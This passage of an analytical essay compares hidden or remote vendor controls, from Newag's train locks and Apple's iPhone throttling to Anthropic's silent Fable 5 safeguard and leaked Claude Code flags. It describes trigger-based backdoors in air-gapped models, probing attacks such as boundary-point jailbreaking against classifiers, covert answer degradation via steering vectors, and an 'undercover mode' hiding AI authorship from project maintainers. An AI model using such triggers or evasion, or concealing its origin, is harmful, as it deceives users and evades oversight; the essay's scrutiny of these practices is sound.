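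The code shows what the software did but not who wrote it, so somebody at a supplier could have written it without Newag's knowledge. The train operators gave evidence against this at sessions of a parliamentary working group, according to the researchers' summary of a follow-up talk, 38C3's *We've not been trained for this* (2024). The operators said they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which took ten minutes. The summary comes from one side of the dispute. If it is accurate, Newag knew how to release the locks, whoever wrote them, and that is enough to make them a hidden vendor behaviour. When Woźniak asked how Newag's technicians had unlocked trains, the spokesperson answered that they had restored the "integrity" of the systems through "diagnostics, verification, and validation".

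The cab displays, which run on a separate system from the main computer, provide another clue. Newag wrote that the displays had shown the hackers warnings about copyright infringement. Woźniak concludes from the information available that these warnings appeared when a train moved after standing still for more than 21 days, the same period as in the lock. If so, whoever programmed the displays expected such a train not to move. Newag's spokesperson said the company did not know what set off the warnings because it had not written them.

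### The proceedings

In July 2024, Krechetov and Savenkova (2024) reported in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that Newag had filed its suit at the District Court of Warsaw, alleging defamation and gross copyright infringement. The group describes the claims as copyright infringement and unfair competition. Newag wants almost six million złoty, about €1.4 million. At the first hearing, on 28 August 2024, Newag asked the court to hold the trial in private, and the judge refused.

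Newag's argument relies partly on the statement that nobody had modified the software. EU law allows the lawful purchaser of a program to decompile it to correct errors. Newag argues that the group only changed a parameter and corrected no error, so the group had no need to decompile anything. Woźniak objects that nobody could have known which parameter to change without first studying the program. Comparing stored values did much to get the first train moving, which supports Newag on one narrow point. But the group had also been reading the code by then, and comparison alone would not have revealed a date rule that had not yet taken effect.

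It is unclear whether the court has ruled since. In its annual accounts, Newag (2026) lists three court cases decided in 2025, two about an agent's commission and one about a supplier's payment, but not its suit against SPS. This is weak evidence that the suit was still open at the end of 2025, because the list is in a note about money Newag might have to pay, and Newag is the claimant in this suit. In an earlier report to investors, Newag (2025) listed two old land disputes as its only material proceedings, though it included proceedings by public authorities and the effect of untrue or misleading information among its business risks.

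The public authorities were slow to investigate. In December 2023, BadCyber knew of no action by the competition and consumer office or the rail regulator. A year later, the group counted six official investigations, two of them criminal, but did not name the authorities in its summary. As of late 2026, it is unclear how any of the investigations has ended, or whether the competition office has reached a decision.

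Public buyers have kept ordering the trains. In January 2026 the region of Lesser Poland signed a contract worth 382.6 million złoty for seven more 45WE Impuls trains, according to Railway News' *Newag Secures PLN 382.6M Order For 7 EMUs From Lesser Poland* (2026). BadCyber had counted four broken-down Impuls trains in Kraków, the region's capital.

### Would the same methods work on a hosted AI model?

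SPS had the trains in its workshop, so it could take out a computer, copy its memory and keep studying the copy whatever Newag did later. The group already knew about the unlock sequence when an update removed it. A subscriber to a hosted AI model has no such copy, so if the vendor removed a hidden behaviour after a newspaper reported it, nobody outside the company could examine the earlier version.

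The group could also compare the locked trains with ones that still ran. For a hosted model, the nearest equivalent is to send the same request from two accounts. This can expose a trigger that depends on the account, country or app version, as long as the two accounts differ in that respect. It will not expose a trigger in the weights, because both accounts use the same weights and would both get the altered answer. The examiner can still vary the request, but has to guess what the trigger might be. The Polish group could instead work backwards from trains that had already locked.

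It also helped that a train either moves or does not, so one attempt was enough to tell whether a change had worked. A chatbot's answers vary anyway, so an examiner would need many attempts to detect a slight decline in their quality.

A system prompt or a check on an account's country is probably no harder to understand than Newag's code, but both sit on the vendor's servers, so an investigator would need the vendor's consent or a legal order to see them. Unlike Newag's code, model weights don't contain coordinates that an investigator could look up on a map, even when the weights can be downloaded.

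Finally, SPS had a strong financial reason to pay for the work. It stood to lose a contract worth $5.5 million and was paying daily penalties, so it could justify hiring three specialists for months. A subscriber to an AI product may not notice a slightly worse answer, and would find it hard to put a price on the loss. A large company that depends on a model could afford a similar investigation, but it could give the investigators only black-box access.

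## What can a vendor change or switch off after the sale?

The locks in the Polish trains needed no contact with the manufacturer, because the rules were already stored in the trains' computers. Many other products stay connected to their makers after the sale, so the maker can add a behaviour that the product did not have when the owner bought it. The maker can also switch off or restrict the product from a distance, which is called remote disablement.

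Disputes about a vendor's power to change or switch off a product after the sale often mix up three questions: whether the vendor has that power, whether it has told the owner, and who can order the vendor to use it.

### How benchmark scores exposed Apple's slowing of iPhones

In autumn 2016 Apple received reports that some iPhones, mainly the 6s and 6s Plus, were shutting down without warning. iPhones shut down as a protective measure when they demand more power than the battery can deliver. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Justin Gutmann v Apple Inc* (2026), a British judgment in a claim on behalf of iPhone owners, sets out the causes. A few batteries were defective. In the other phones, ageing batteries delivered less power while newer apps, such as Snapchat, demanded more.

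Apple released its remedy on 23 January 2017 in iOS 10.2.1, an update to the phone's operating system. A new function checked the temperature, remaining charge and battery wear. If these indicated a risk of shutdown, it limited how much power the phone's parts could draw, for example by dimming the display or capping the speed of the main and graphics processors. Apple accepts that some owners would have noticed a darker screen, a quieter speaker or apps that opened more slowly, but maintains that the function did not noticeably affect the vast majority.

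The update's release notes mentioned only "bug fixes" and better security. In February Apple added that the update "improves power management during peak workloads to avoid unexpected shutdowns", but did not mention the drawback. Owners could postpone the update, but they could not install it without the new function.

In September 2017, users of Geekbench, a program that measures processor speed, complained that their iPhones were slow. Its maker, Primate Labs, found no obvious cause and could not reproduce the problem, according to *iPhone Performances and their Batteries* (Poole, 2018), slides that the company's founder prepared for Canada's parliament. Primate Labs may have tested phones with healthy batteries, which would have run at full speed. In December, a Reddit post advised owners of slow iPhones to replace the battery, and other users who did so found that their scores rose.

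Geekbench uploads its users' results to an online database, so Poole could look for a pattern across about 120,000 results from the iPhone 6s and iPhone 7. He left out phones in low-power mode and plotted the scores separately for each version of iOS. Under iOS 10.2.0, iPhone 6s scores formed a single peak around the average (Geekbench, 2017). Several smaller peaks appeared at lower scores under 10.2.1 and were more pronounced under 11.2.0.

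Batteries wear out gradually, so Poole concluded that wear alone could not explain such an abrupt change between two versions. The separate peaks also suggest a set of fixed speed limits, since wear alone would probably have spread the scores more evenly. The iPhone 7's scores looked the same under 10.2.0, 10.2.1 and 11.1.2, and changed only under 11.2.0, when Apple had apparently extended the function to that model. A fault in Geekbench, or in 10.2.1 as a whole, would probably have affected both phones at once.

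People chose to run the speed test, many of them perhaps because their phones felt slow, so the results do not show what share of all iPhones Apple had slowed. Poole also compared 192 Canadian results with 1,580 American ones and found similar patterns.

Unlike Volkswagen's software, Apple's did not detect when it was being tested. Geekbench runs the processor as fast as it will go, and Apple had capped that speed. If the software had lifted the cap whenever Geekbench was running, Poole's charts would have shown nothing unusual.

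### Apple's reasons and the settlements

Apple responded on 20 December 2017 with a statement about the limits of ageing lithium-ion batteries (Gray, 2017, *Yes, Apple Is Slowing Down Your Old iPhone*). Eight days later it apologised. *Apple Responds to iPhone Battery Controversy* (Nusca, 2017) reports that the company denied it would ever degrade a product to make customers upgrade. Apple cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29 and promised an update that would show owners more about their battery's condition.

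Apple had a reasonable case for the function itself, since a slower phone is arguably better than one that shuts down in the middle of a call. In its defence to the British claim, Apple said it had not mentioned the function because it did not yet have comprehensive data on how it worked in daily use and wanted natural feedback from owners. It feared that people who had been warned of a slowdown would report one. Complaints did increase after Apple published its explanation.

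Medical researchers keep patients unaware of which treatment they are getting for much the same reason, but those patients have agreed to this, and iPhone owners had not. The increase in complaints is also ambiguous, because owners whose phones really had slowed down had only just learned why. If Apple knew enough by December to extend the function to the iPhone 7, it is hard to see why the company still needed to keep quiet about it. The claimant's lawyers add that Apple had already tested the function extensively and released several trial versions of the update.

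Whatever Apple's motive, its silence could cost owners money. Poole pointed out that an owner who did not know about the function would think of replacing the phone when a new battery would be enough.

In 2020 Apple agreed to pay between $310 million and $500 million to settle a US class action. The expected payment was $25 per phone, depending on how many owners claimed (Fortune, 2020). Some owners eventually received as much as $92 (Engadget, *Your payments from Apple’s ‘batterygate’ settlement may finally be on the way*), presumably because fewer people claimed than expected.

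Apple paid $113 million in a separate settlement with California and 33 other states, which also dealt with the concealment. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra Announces $113 Million Multistate Settlement Against Apple* (2020), Apple must clearly notify affected owners when an iOS update materially changes processing performance, show the battery's condition in the phone's settings, and keep a web page explaining how it manages performance.

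The British claim now depends almost entirely on concealment. The claimant, Justin Gutmann, accepts that the phones were not defective, that introducing the function was not in itself an abuse of Apple's market position, and that Apple did not slow phones to sell new ones. Apple argued that a lack of transparency cannot by itself be an abuse of a dominant position. In March 2026 the Competition Appeal Tribunal refused to dismiss the whole claim on that ground, finding it arguable that a lack of transparency could even be the dominant factor in an abuse. Its order of 27 May 2026 removed from the claim any conduct from 29 March 2018, after the release of iOS 11.3, and any phones that already had the function when their owners first used them. The tribunal has not yet decided whether Apple broke the law.

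### What Ruter found when it tested two buses inside a mountain

Owners began to ask questions after Apple had used its update channel, but the Norwegian public transport operator Ruter wanted to know in advance what a manufacturer could do. Ruter serves Oslo and the surrounding area, and its fleet includes more than 100 electric buses from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong.

In 2025 Ruter had two buses driven into a disused mine at Sandvika, west of Oslo, for what Bus-News calls the "Lion Cage" test. One was a new Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. The rock blocked external signals, so the testers could study the buses' communications in isolation. They examined whether a bus could send out images from its cameras and whether its maker could interfere with it remotely. Ruter published the results on 28 October, according to Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway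 stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’*.

The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not transmit pictures. The Yutong could receive software updates over the air, but the VDL bus could not. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes a Romanian SIM card that connected the Yutong to the mobile network. The manufacturer could use this connection to reach the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. Experts also found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use, and the platform's provider has since fixed them.

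Ruter did not report finding a command designed to stop the bus, or any sign that Yutong had ever interfered with a bus. Nobody could drive the bus remotely. The Danish operator Movia, which heard the findings at a conference, said they showed that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of it. Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) quotes Movia as adding that the Norwegian advisers think the problem affects all vehicles with this kind of electronics. The VDL bus was safer in this respect because it lacked over-the-air updates, which other European manufacturers are now introducing. Mercedes-Benz, for instance, offers them on its new eIntouro.

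Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said the unit handling data connections has no physical link to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said updates need the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions.

This reply addresses a somewhat different claim. Ruter had said that Yutong could reach the battery and power supply, and a bus without power will stop even if nobody can steer it remotely. But if Yutong's updates can affect only comfort and diagnostics, as the company says, it could not stop a bus this way even in theory. Testers could largely settle the matter by trying, with Yutong's help, to change a harmless setting in the power system of an isolated bus without the operator's approval. Ruter's published findings describe the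 access but no such attempt.

A maker's control can differ between countries. According to routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025), Yutong's British dealer, Pelican, said that over-the-air updates are not available on buses sold in the UK, and that its staff instead visit the vehicle after the operator has agreed in writing. Pelican added that any operator could unplug the SIM card without affecting how the bus drives. The Norwegian investigators agreed that removing the card would prevent remote deactivation, but warned that it would also stop other connected services, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*.

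Ruter chose to keep the connection and control it. The Yutong bus has only one route between the outside world and its critical systems, so a firewall on that route can isolate the bus. Ruter is also delaying incoming signals so that it can examine updates before they reach the bus. The experts warned that this will become harder as manufacturers add driver assistance and connect more of a bus's systems to one another.

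Other operators have reacted cautiously. Movia plans to tighten security on its buses, Hemmer-Hansen reported in September in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (2026). A Danish review found no documented weakness specific to Chinese buses, according to *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over a kill switch

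In 2026 the US government raised the same worry about an AI model. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract in summer 2025, and the company's Claude models were in use on military systems. On 4 March Anthropic received a letter from the Department of War, as the government now calls the Defense Department, designating it a supply-chain risk to national security. Anthropic's chief executive replied the next day in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the designation was not legally sound and that the company would challenge it in court. He also said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

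According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon complained that Anthropic was interfering in how the military could use its technology. The government also argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war.

That realistically describes what a vendor can do with a hosted model, because the vendor controls the servers. Anthropic answered that the military's classified systems are built differently. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes a 20 March court declaration in which Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, stated that the company had "never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working" or to alter how it functions in military operations.

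According to AIChief's summary of the architecture Ramasamy described, Claude runs on a government-secured system that is managed by a contractor and air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. By the same account, Anthropic has no access to the model once it is there and cannot send an update by itself, because the Pentagon has to approve any change and take action to install it. In an April filing to a federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic added that it cannot see how the military uses the deployed model, and that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

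The two sides therefore disagreed partly about a fact that engineers can check. Engineers could trace every connection into and out of the system and list everyone with an administrator's account, including the contractor's staff. They could compute a short code, called a digital fingerprint, from the contents of the model's files, then compute it again later to check that the files had not changed. They could also set the system's clock forward by a year to see whether the software stops when a licence expires.

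The Pentagon and its contractor are better placed than Anthropic to do all this, because they control the machines. Most customers who doubt a vendor's assurance can't. If the system is as Ramasamy described it, Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely. Any remaining way to do so would depend on people, such as a contractor's employee who installs an unapproved file.

Testing the model before deployment addresses a different risk, that Claude might already contain an unwanted behaviour. Testers can see how it answers the requests they try, but they cannot try every request, so they could miss a rare trigger. Ramasamy also denied that there was a hidden backdoor, but in that context he seems to have meant a secret way into the system, not a backdoor trained into the weights, which would need no connection to the vendor. Nothing in the reported filings suggests that Claude's weights contain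 one.

A vendor can also influence how the military uses a model in a more ordinary way, by training it to refuse certain tasks. The model will keep refusing them on an air-gapped machine. If the vendor has disclosed the refusals, the buyer can consider this restriction before signing. Anthropic could also decline to supply a newer version, but the Pentagon would still have the old one.

Anthropic gave the appeals court its account of the architecture in its April filing. It is unclear whether any court has since ruled on the accuracy of that account, or how the challenge to the designation ended.

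### How an export-control order cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, less than two months after the April filing, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day, it had received a US export-control directive to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Willison (2026) reproduced the company's statement.

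The US directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, so the headline *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos* (2026) is not quite accurate. Anthropic said that it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying. Blocking foreign countries would not have been enough, because the order also applied to foreign nationals living in the United States, and an email address and a payment card do not establish citizenship. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says that AI companies and their customers may now need internal controls to establish users' nationality.

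Access returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the suspension. Until then, American citizens had no access either, although the directive was not aimed at them. A company that had built a product on Fable 5 could switch to another Claude model, but it would have had to check that its instructions still worked and that the answers were still good enough. Customers had no time to prepare. Those who chose Fable 5 because weaker models could not do the work may have had no adequate substitute from Anthropic.

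The suspension was remote disablement, but it was not a hidden vendor behaviour, because Anthropic announced it and customers could easily see that the models were gone. By contrast, Fable 5's silent safeguard had at first weakened some answers without notice. The reason for the suspension was much less clear. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so the company had to rely partly on its own understanding of why it was cutting customers off.

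The suspension is consistent with Ramasamy's March declaration, which concerned copies of Claude on machines that Anthropic could not reach. The June order took effect through servers that Anthropic controlled. A government employee using the ordinary hosted service would be in the same position as any other subscriber.

### Which of the three questions can an owner check?

The owner of a device can often check whether the maker can interfere with it. Ruter's test, which required specialists and a mine, established that the Yutong accepted updates over the air and the VDL did not. It is harder to find out everything the maker could do with such a connection, because an update can add new functions that studying the current firmware cannot show. It matters more which systems an update can reach and whether the owner can refuse it.

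Subscribers to a hosted AI model don't need to investigate whether the vendor can change or withdraw it, because any vendor that hosts a model can. The useful questions are about the contract, such as how much notice the vendor must give and whether customers can stay on an older version.

Owners can check disclosure by comparing what the vendor has told them with what the product does. The public release notes for iOS 10.2.1 did not mention that the update slowed some phones, and this omission became visible only when Poole had thousands of measurements to compare with the notes. Owners who have not noticed a change seldom have a reason to make such a comparison. Vendors can also disclose that they are able to change a product without disclosing each change. iPhone owners knew that Apple could update their phones, but they could not tell from this why some phones had become slow.

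Testing a product cannot show who can order the vendor to act. An engineer who examined the SIM card in a Yutong bus in Oslo would find the same connection whether or not Chinese officials could make Yutong stop the bus. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, describes Yutong as partly owned by the Chinese government, while Nahverkehrspraxis calls it a private company. Even knowing who owns Yutong would not establish whether officials could give that order.

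Someone testing Fable 5 on the morning of 12 June, just before the suspension, would have found a working model and no sign that the government was about to intervene. Buyers can study the laws that apply to a vendor, but governments can issue new orders, and a buyer's contract with the vendor does not bind those governments. A cautious buyer would therefore assume that anyone with legal power over a vendor can use the vendor's technical control. The buyer can reduce that risk without predicting anyone's intentions by removing the control, as Ruter is trying to do with its firewalls.

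### What running a fixed copy removes, and what it leaves

The most thorough way to remove a vendor's control over an AI model is to run a fixed copy on one's own machines. To produce an answer, a program turns the request into numbers, combines them with the model's weights, and turns the result back into text, none of which requires contact with the company that trained the model. If the program does not need approval from a licence server and the holder blocks automatic updates, the vendor cannot change the copy or stop it from working. An order like the one in June could make it illegal to use the copy, but the copy would still work.

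The owner has to make sure that the copy does not change. Comparing digital fingerprints shows whether the file has changed since the owner tested it. If a contractor runs the machines, the owner also needs evidence that this file is producing the answers. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running, is meant to provide that evidence.

But a fixed copy keeps any behaviour that training has put into its weights, even if the machine is disconnected. The Polish train that reported a failed compressor on 21 November had received no signal that day, because its computer needed only the date. A model could react to a date in the same way if the date appeared in its system prompt or in a document it reads. The calculation would be the same as for any other request, and the file's fingerprint would still match.

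An air gap does not keep out triggers either. People use a military model to process reports, messages and other documents, many of which come from outside the system. If the model had a backdoor triggered by a certain phrase, somebody who knew the phrase could put it in a document and wait for a user to load the file. The vendor would have no connection to the machine and might never learn whether the attempt had worked. The backdoor would also be limited to what the model can do on that system. A model that only drafts summaries could produce a misleading one, while a model with permission to run commands could do more damage.

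Keeping a copy fixed also prevents the vendor from correcting mistakes or security weaknesses in it, and newer models soon outperform it. A holder who accepts a new version gets new weights, and tests of the old version do not show whether the new one contains a hidden trigger. The Pentagon's right to approve each change gives it time to test every version before installation, but it has to repeat the tests each time.

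## Which conditional behaviours have AI companies kept from their users?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a silent safeguard, a restriction that weakened the model's answers to certain requests without telling the people who made them. The model's other new safeguards used visible fallback, which passes a flagged request to a weaker model, in this case Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

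The silent safeguard applied to "requests targeting frontier LLM development". LLMs, or large language models, are the AI models behind chatbots, and frontier models are the most capable ones. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of chips for machine learning. Anthropic has since replaced this part of the system card, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, and Mowshowitz, in the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quote much of the original wording.

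### How the safeguard weakened an answer

Fable 5 still answered a flagged request itself, but Anthropic limited how useful the answer would be. It named three methods as examples:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. The vendor might add an instruction to give only general advice, which the user would not see.
- Steering vectors change the model's internal activity while it writes. At each stage of its calculation the model produces a long list of numbers, h. Researchers can find a direction v in these numbers that goes with some behaviour, such as giving detailed technical help, and add a multiple of it: h′ = h + αv. A negative α suppresses the behaviour. The stored weights do not change.
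- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of extra numbers that adjust the weights. In a common version, a grid of weights W becomes W + BA, where B and A are much thinner grids. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A might hold 65,536 between them. The vendor can store this adjustment separately and apply it only to flagged requests.

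In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks why a training run keeps stalling on 2,000 chips. With visible fallback, the engineer would get an answer from Opus 4.8 and a notice that Opus 4.8 had written it. Under the silent safeguard, Fable 5 might list several plausible causes but leave out the most likely one, and the reply would look ordinary. Anthropic did not explain in the quoted passage which method it used for which requests, or how much worse the answers became.

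It is difficult to weaken a model on one subject without damaging its other work. Anthropic disclosed elsewhere in the card that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, along with behaviour that resembled distress. It said the version it launched did not increase these signs of distress.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It could still have affected a few customers often. If those organisations sent 1% of all requests and accounted for all the affected ones, the safeguard would have affected 3% of their requests. If they sent only 0.1%, it would have affected 30%.

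### What Anthropic told users at the launch

In its launch post, Anthropic listed three areas that Fable 5's classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered instead. This was accurate for those three areas, but nothing in the post suggested a fourth, which Anthropic described only in the system card. Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to that passage.

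Some press accounts called this the distillation safeguard, but distillation had a separate classifier that was visible from the start. Anthropic had stated that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model, yet Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that the silent version switched the user to a less capable one. The mistake matters because switching models can leave traces, such as a different model name in the data sent to the app, while steering the same model might leave none.

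### The reversal

Criticism began within hours of the release. On 10 June, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic would make the safeguard visible. It admitted it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a fuller explanation from Anthropic's developer account on X. The company said it had wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. People can probe a visible safeguard, it said, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. By its account, an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target and flag very few harmless requests by mistake. The company now accepted that users should be able to see which safeguards applied to them and why.

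From that week, flagged requests visibly fell back to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology already did. Anthropic warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests until it improved the classifiers.

On 11 June it also revised the system card. The changelog records that an earlier version described different safeguards, but the main passage now covers only visible fallback. A later section still mentions that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". The current card no longer includes the 0.03% estimate or the statement that users would not be notified.

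### The case for silence

A notice helps somebody trying to get around a safeguard, because they can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. Software can try thousands of versions. The UK AI Security Institute has published an attack called boundary-point jailbreaking, which improves a prompt step by step using only whether a classifier flagged the previous attempt.

Without a notice, the attacker receives a plausible answer either way and has to judge whether it is as good as it should be. This takes more time and resources, especially for somebody who has never seen the model's best work on the subject. A visible classifier has to catch more requests to withstand probing, including many harmless ones that resemble the forbidden ones. Mowshowitz quotes a user who claimed that Fable 5 would help with research on how models work as long as the requests kept mentioning safety.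 He suspects that such posts were mostly jokes, but they describe how people would learn to avoid a visible classifier.

Anthropic wrote in the revised card that it restricted these requests because it was concerned about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. It was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but they would do little to stop a company willing to break them. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards also protected an American advantage in chips and the software that runs them, because foreign adversaries could otherwise use Claude to optimise their own chips.

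These are reasons to restrict the requests, which a visible fallback also does. Hiding the restriction from users has to be justified by the separate argument about probing, which Anthropic did not apply consistently. It considered misuse in cybersecurity and biology dangerous enough to justify much broader classifiers, yet it notified users in both areas. Anthropic's explanation suggests that the main difference was time. It had worked on the visible safeguards for months, and it could release the new one sooner by keeping it silent.

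Vendors can also make probing harder without hiding the result. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It now also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those flagged as frontier development, and says this is to disrupt coordinated attacks. Someone who sends thousands of test requests pays for nearly all of them, while an honest customer pays for the occasional request that the classifier blocks by mistake.

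### The case against silence

After the reversal, Anthropic asked people to report wrongly flagged requests through a command in its coding tool, a button on the notice or an appeal form. None of these would have helped with the silent version, because users can't report a mistake they don't know about.

The 0.03% estimate does not show how many requests the classifier flagged by mistake. Suppose that in every 10,000 requests, it flagged two real attempts to build a frontier model and one harmless request. Its error rate on harmless requests would be only about 0.01%, but a third of the weakened answers would go to people who had done nothing to justify them. Anthropic believed that false positives were very rare, but nobody outside the company could check.

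A mistake could also do more damage than a refusal would. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another model within minutes, but one who gets a subtly worse answer may spend weeks on the wrong approach or abandon a good idea because the code did not work. Someone comparing AI models on training tasks would record a low score for Fable 5 and might publish it as a measure of the model's ability. Neither Goldman nor Mowshowitz identifies an answer that the safeguard made worse, but that is weak evidence that there were none, because the safeguard was meant to be hard to notice.

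Mowshowitz argues that suspicion of the safeguard did more harm than the safeguard itself. If the safeguard affects 0.03% of requests but people worry about 3% of them, every odd answer about machine learning starts to look like sabotage. On this view, it would be better to openly downgrade ten times as many requests to Opus 4.8. Users would be annoyed more often, but they would still get an answer and know which model it came from.

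The other main objection concerned Anthropic's commercial interest. The safeguard hindered Anthropic's competitors, and the company had recently filed confidentially to go public. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a pretext for monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead an Anthropic project to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such abilities slows science. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research. He argued that if the aim was to slow progress at the frontier, the leading company should refrain from using the model for that research and let everyone else use it.

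Howard's proposal would slow the leader, but it would not address Anthropic's stated concern that rivals might be less careful. Whether the restriction reduces danger therefore depends on whether Anthropic is more careful than the companies it holds back, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that. Mowshowitz considers it legitimate for a company to stop customers from using its product to build competitors. But customers who know about such a restriction can go elsewhere, and Anthropic took away that choice by keeping the restriction silent.

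Mowshowitz also notes that every AI company limits some answers in ways users cannot see, for instance by training models to avoid sexual or violent material. This weakens the claim that Anthropic had done something entirely new. But a model trained this way often refuses openly or visibly avoids the subject, whereas Fable 5's safeguard was supposed to leave an answer that still seemed helpful.

Visible fallback is better on balance, even though silence allowed a narrower safeguard and Anthropic warned that a visible one would produce more false positives. While the safeguard was silent, only Anthropic could tell how narrow it was, and customers had no way to notice if it later grew.

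### What happens to these requests now

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers the later Fable 5.1, still lists a narrow set of frontier development tasks that can trigger a switch, including distributed training infrastructure, machine-learning chip design, and low-level programs for certain non-standard chips. When the classifier flags one of these tasks, the user sees a notice and the answer is labelled with the model that wrote it. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead.

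The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a fallback. This would be especially confusing under a silent safeguard, because rewording the question would not remove the cause.

Developers who use the API receive a category with each refusal. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, one category is "frontier_llm", and harmless machine-learning work can trigger it.

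It is less clear how Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, treats these requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as having strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the two models differ only in that Mythos 5.2 has more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two areas. A restriction on frontier development could apply to both models without showing up in that comparison. Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mentions classifiers for frontier development, so the company has probably kept a visible restriction across its newer models.

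Anthropic's commitment to visibility is public, and breaking it would harm the company if an employee or a leaked document revealed the breach. Customers still have to rely on that commitment, because they would see no notice whether a safeguard had acted silently or had not acted at all.

### How Moonshot disclosed a weaker model

By contrast, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro and announced that it had done so.

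Everyone who uses Kimi K3.1 Pro gets the same weakened hacking ability. No classifier treats some customers or requests differently, so users don't need to wonder whether a particular question was flagged. A security company can read about the limitation before choosing the model. Outsiders can also test how well the model handles hacking tasks, but they can't tell how much ability it lost without a version trained on the removed material.

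This method also weakens the model for people who defend computer systems, and Moonshot cannot restore the ability for a trusted customer by switching off a filter. Anthropic can do that with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because both use the same weights.

### Flags in the leaked source of Claude Code

Anthropic disclosed Fable 5's safeguard in a document that few people read, but it revealed the conditional behaviours in Claude Code, its programming tool, by accident. On 30 March 2026 it published a version of the tool with a source map, a file that turns scrambled code back into readable code. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain company, noticed the file and published the code it revealed. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the code ran to more than 512,000 lines, and people had made over 40,000 copies before Anthropic removed it.

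One flag concerned distillation. alex000kim, a programmer who examined the leaked code, found that Claude Code could ask Anthropic's server to add descriptions of fake tools to the system prompt. A competitor who recorded the traffic to train another model would then record the decoys too. The request went out only if four conditions held:

- Anthropic had built that copy of the program with the feature included.
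- The user was running the official command-line tool.
- The tool was connected directly to Anthropic and not to another provider.
- A setting that Anthropic controls remotely was on.

Because of the last condition, no one can tell from the code alone how many users, if any, received decoys. The condition also lets Anthropic switch the feature on in an installed copy without an update. The protection was weak because a competitor could delete the request for decoys before it reached the server. alex000kim estimated that anyone serious about copying the model would find a way around it within about an hour of reading the source.

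The decoys were not aimed at ordinary users, but it is unclear whether they would have worsened the answers those users received. Descriptions of nonexistent tools give a model more text to process and could conceivably lead it to try to call one. Users who noticed such an error would have had little reason to suspect that a measure against copying had caused it.

The leaked code also contained an "undercover mode" that instructed the model not to mention Anthropic's internal code names or the name Claude Code when working on software projects outside the company, so Anthropic's employees could contribute code to public projects without any sign that an AI had written it.

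Accounts differ on who could use this mode. *Inside Claude Code* presents it as a feature of the tool and suggests that it might let Anthropic test unannounced models or work with undisclosed partners. alex000kim found that building the public version removes the working part of the function. This more specific finding suggests that the mode was only for Anthropic's staff. In that case, it kept information from the maintainers of public projects rather than from Claude Code's customers. The maintainers might have reviewed a contribution differently if they had known its origin.

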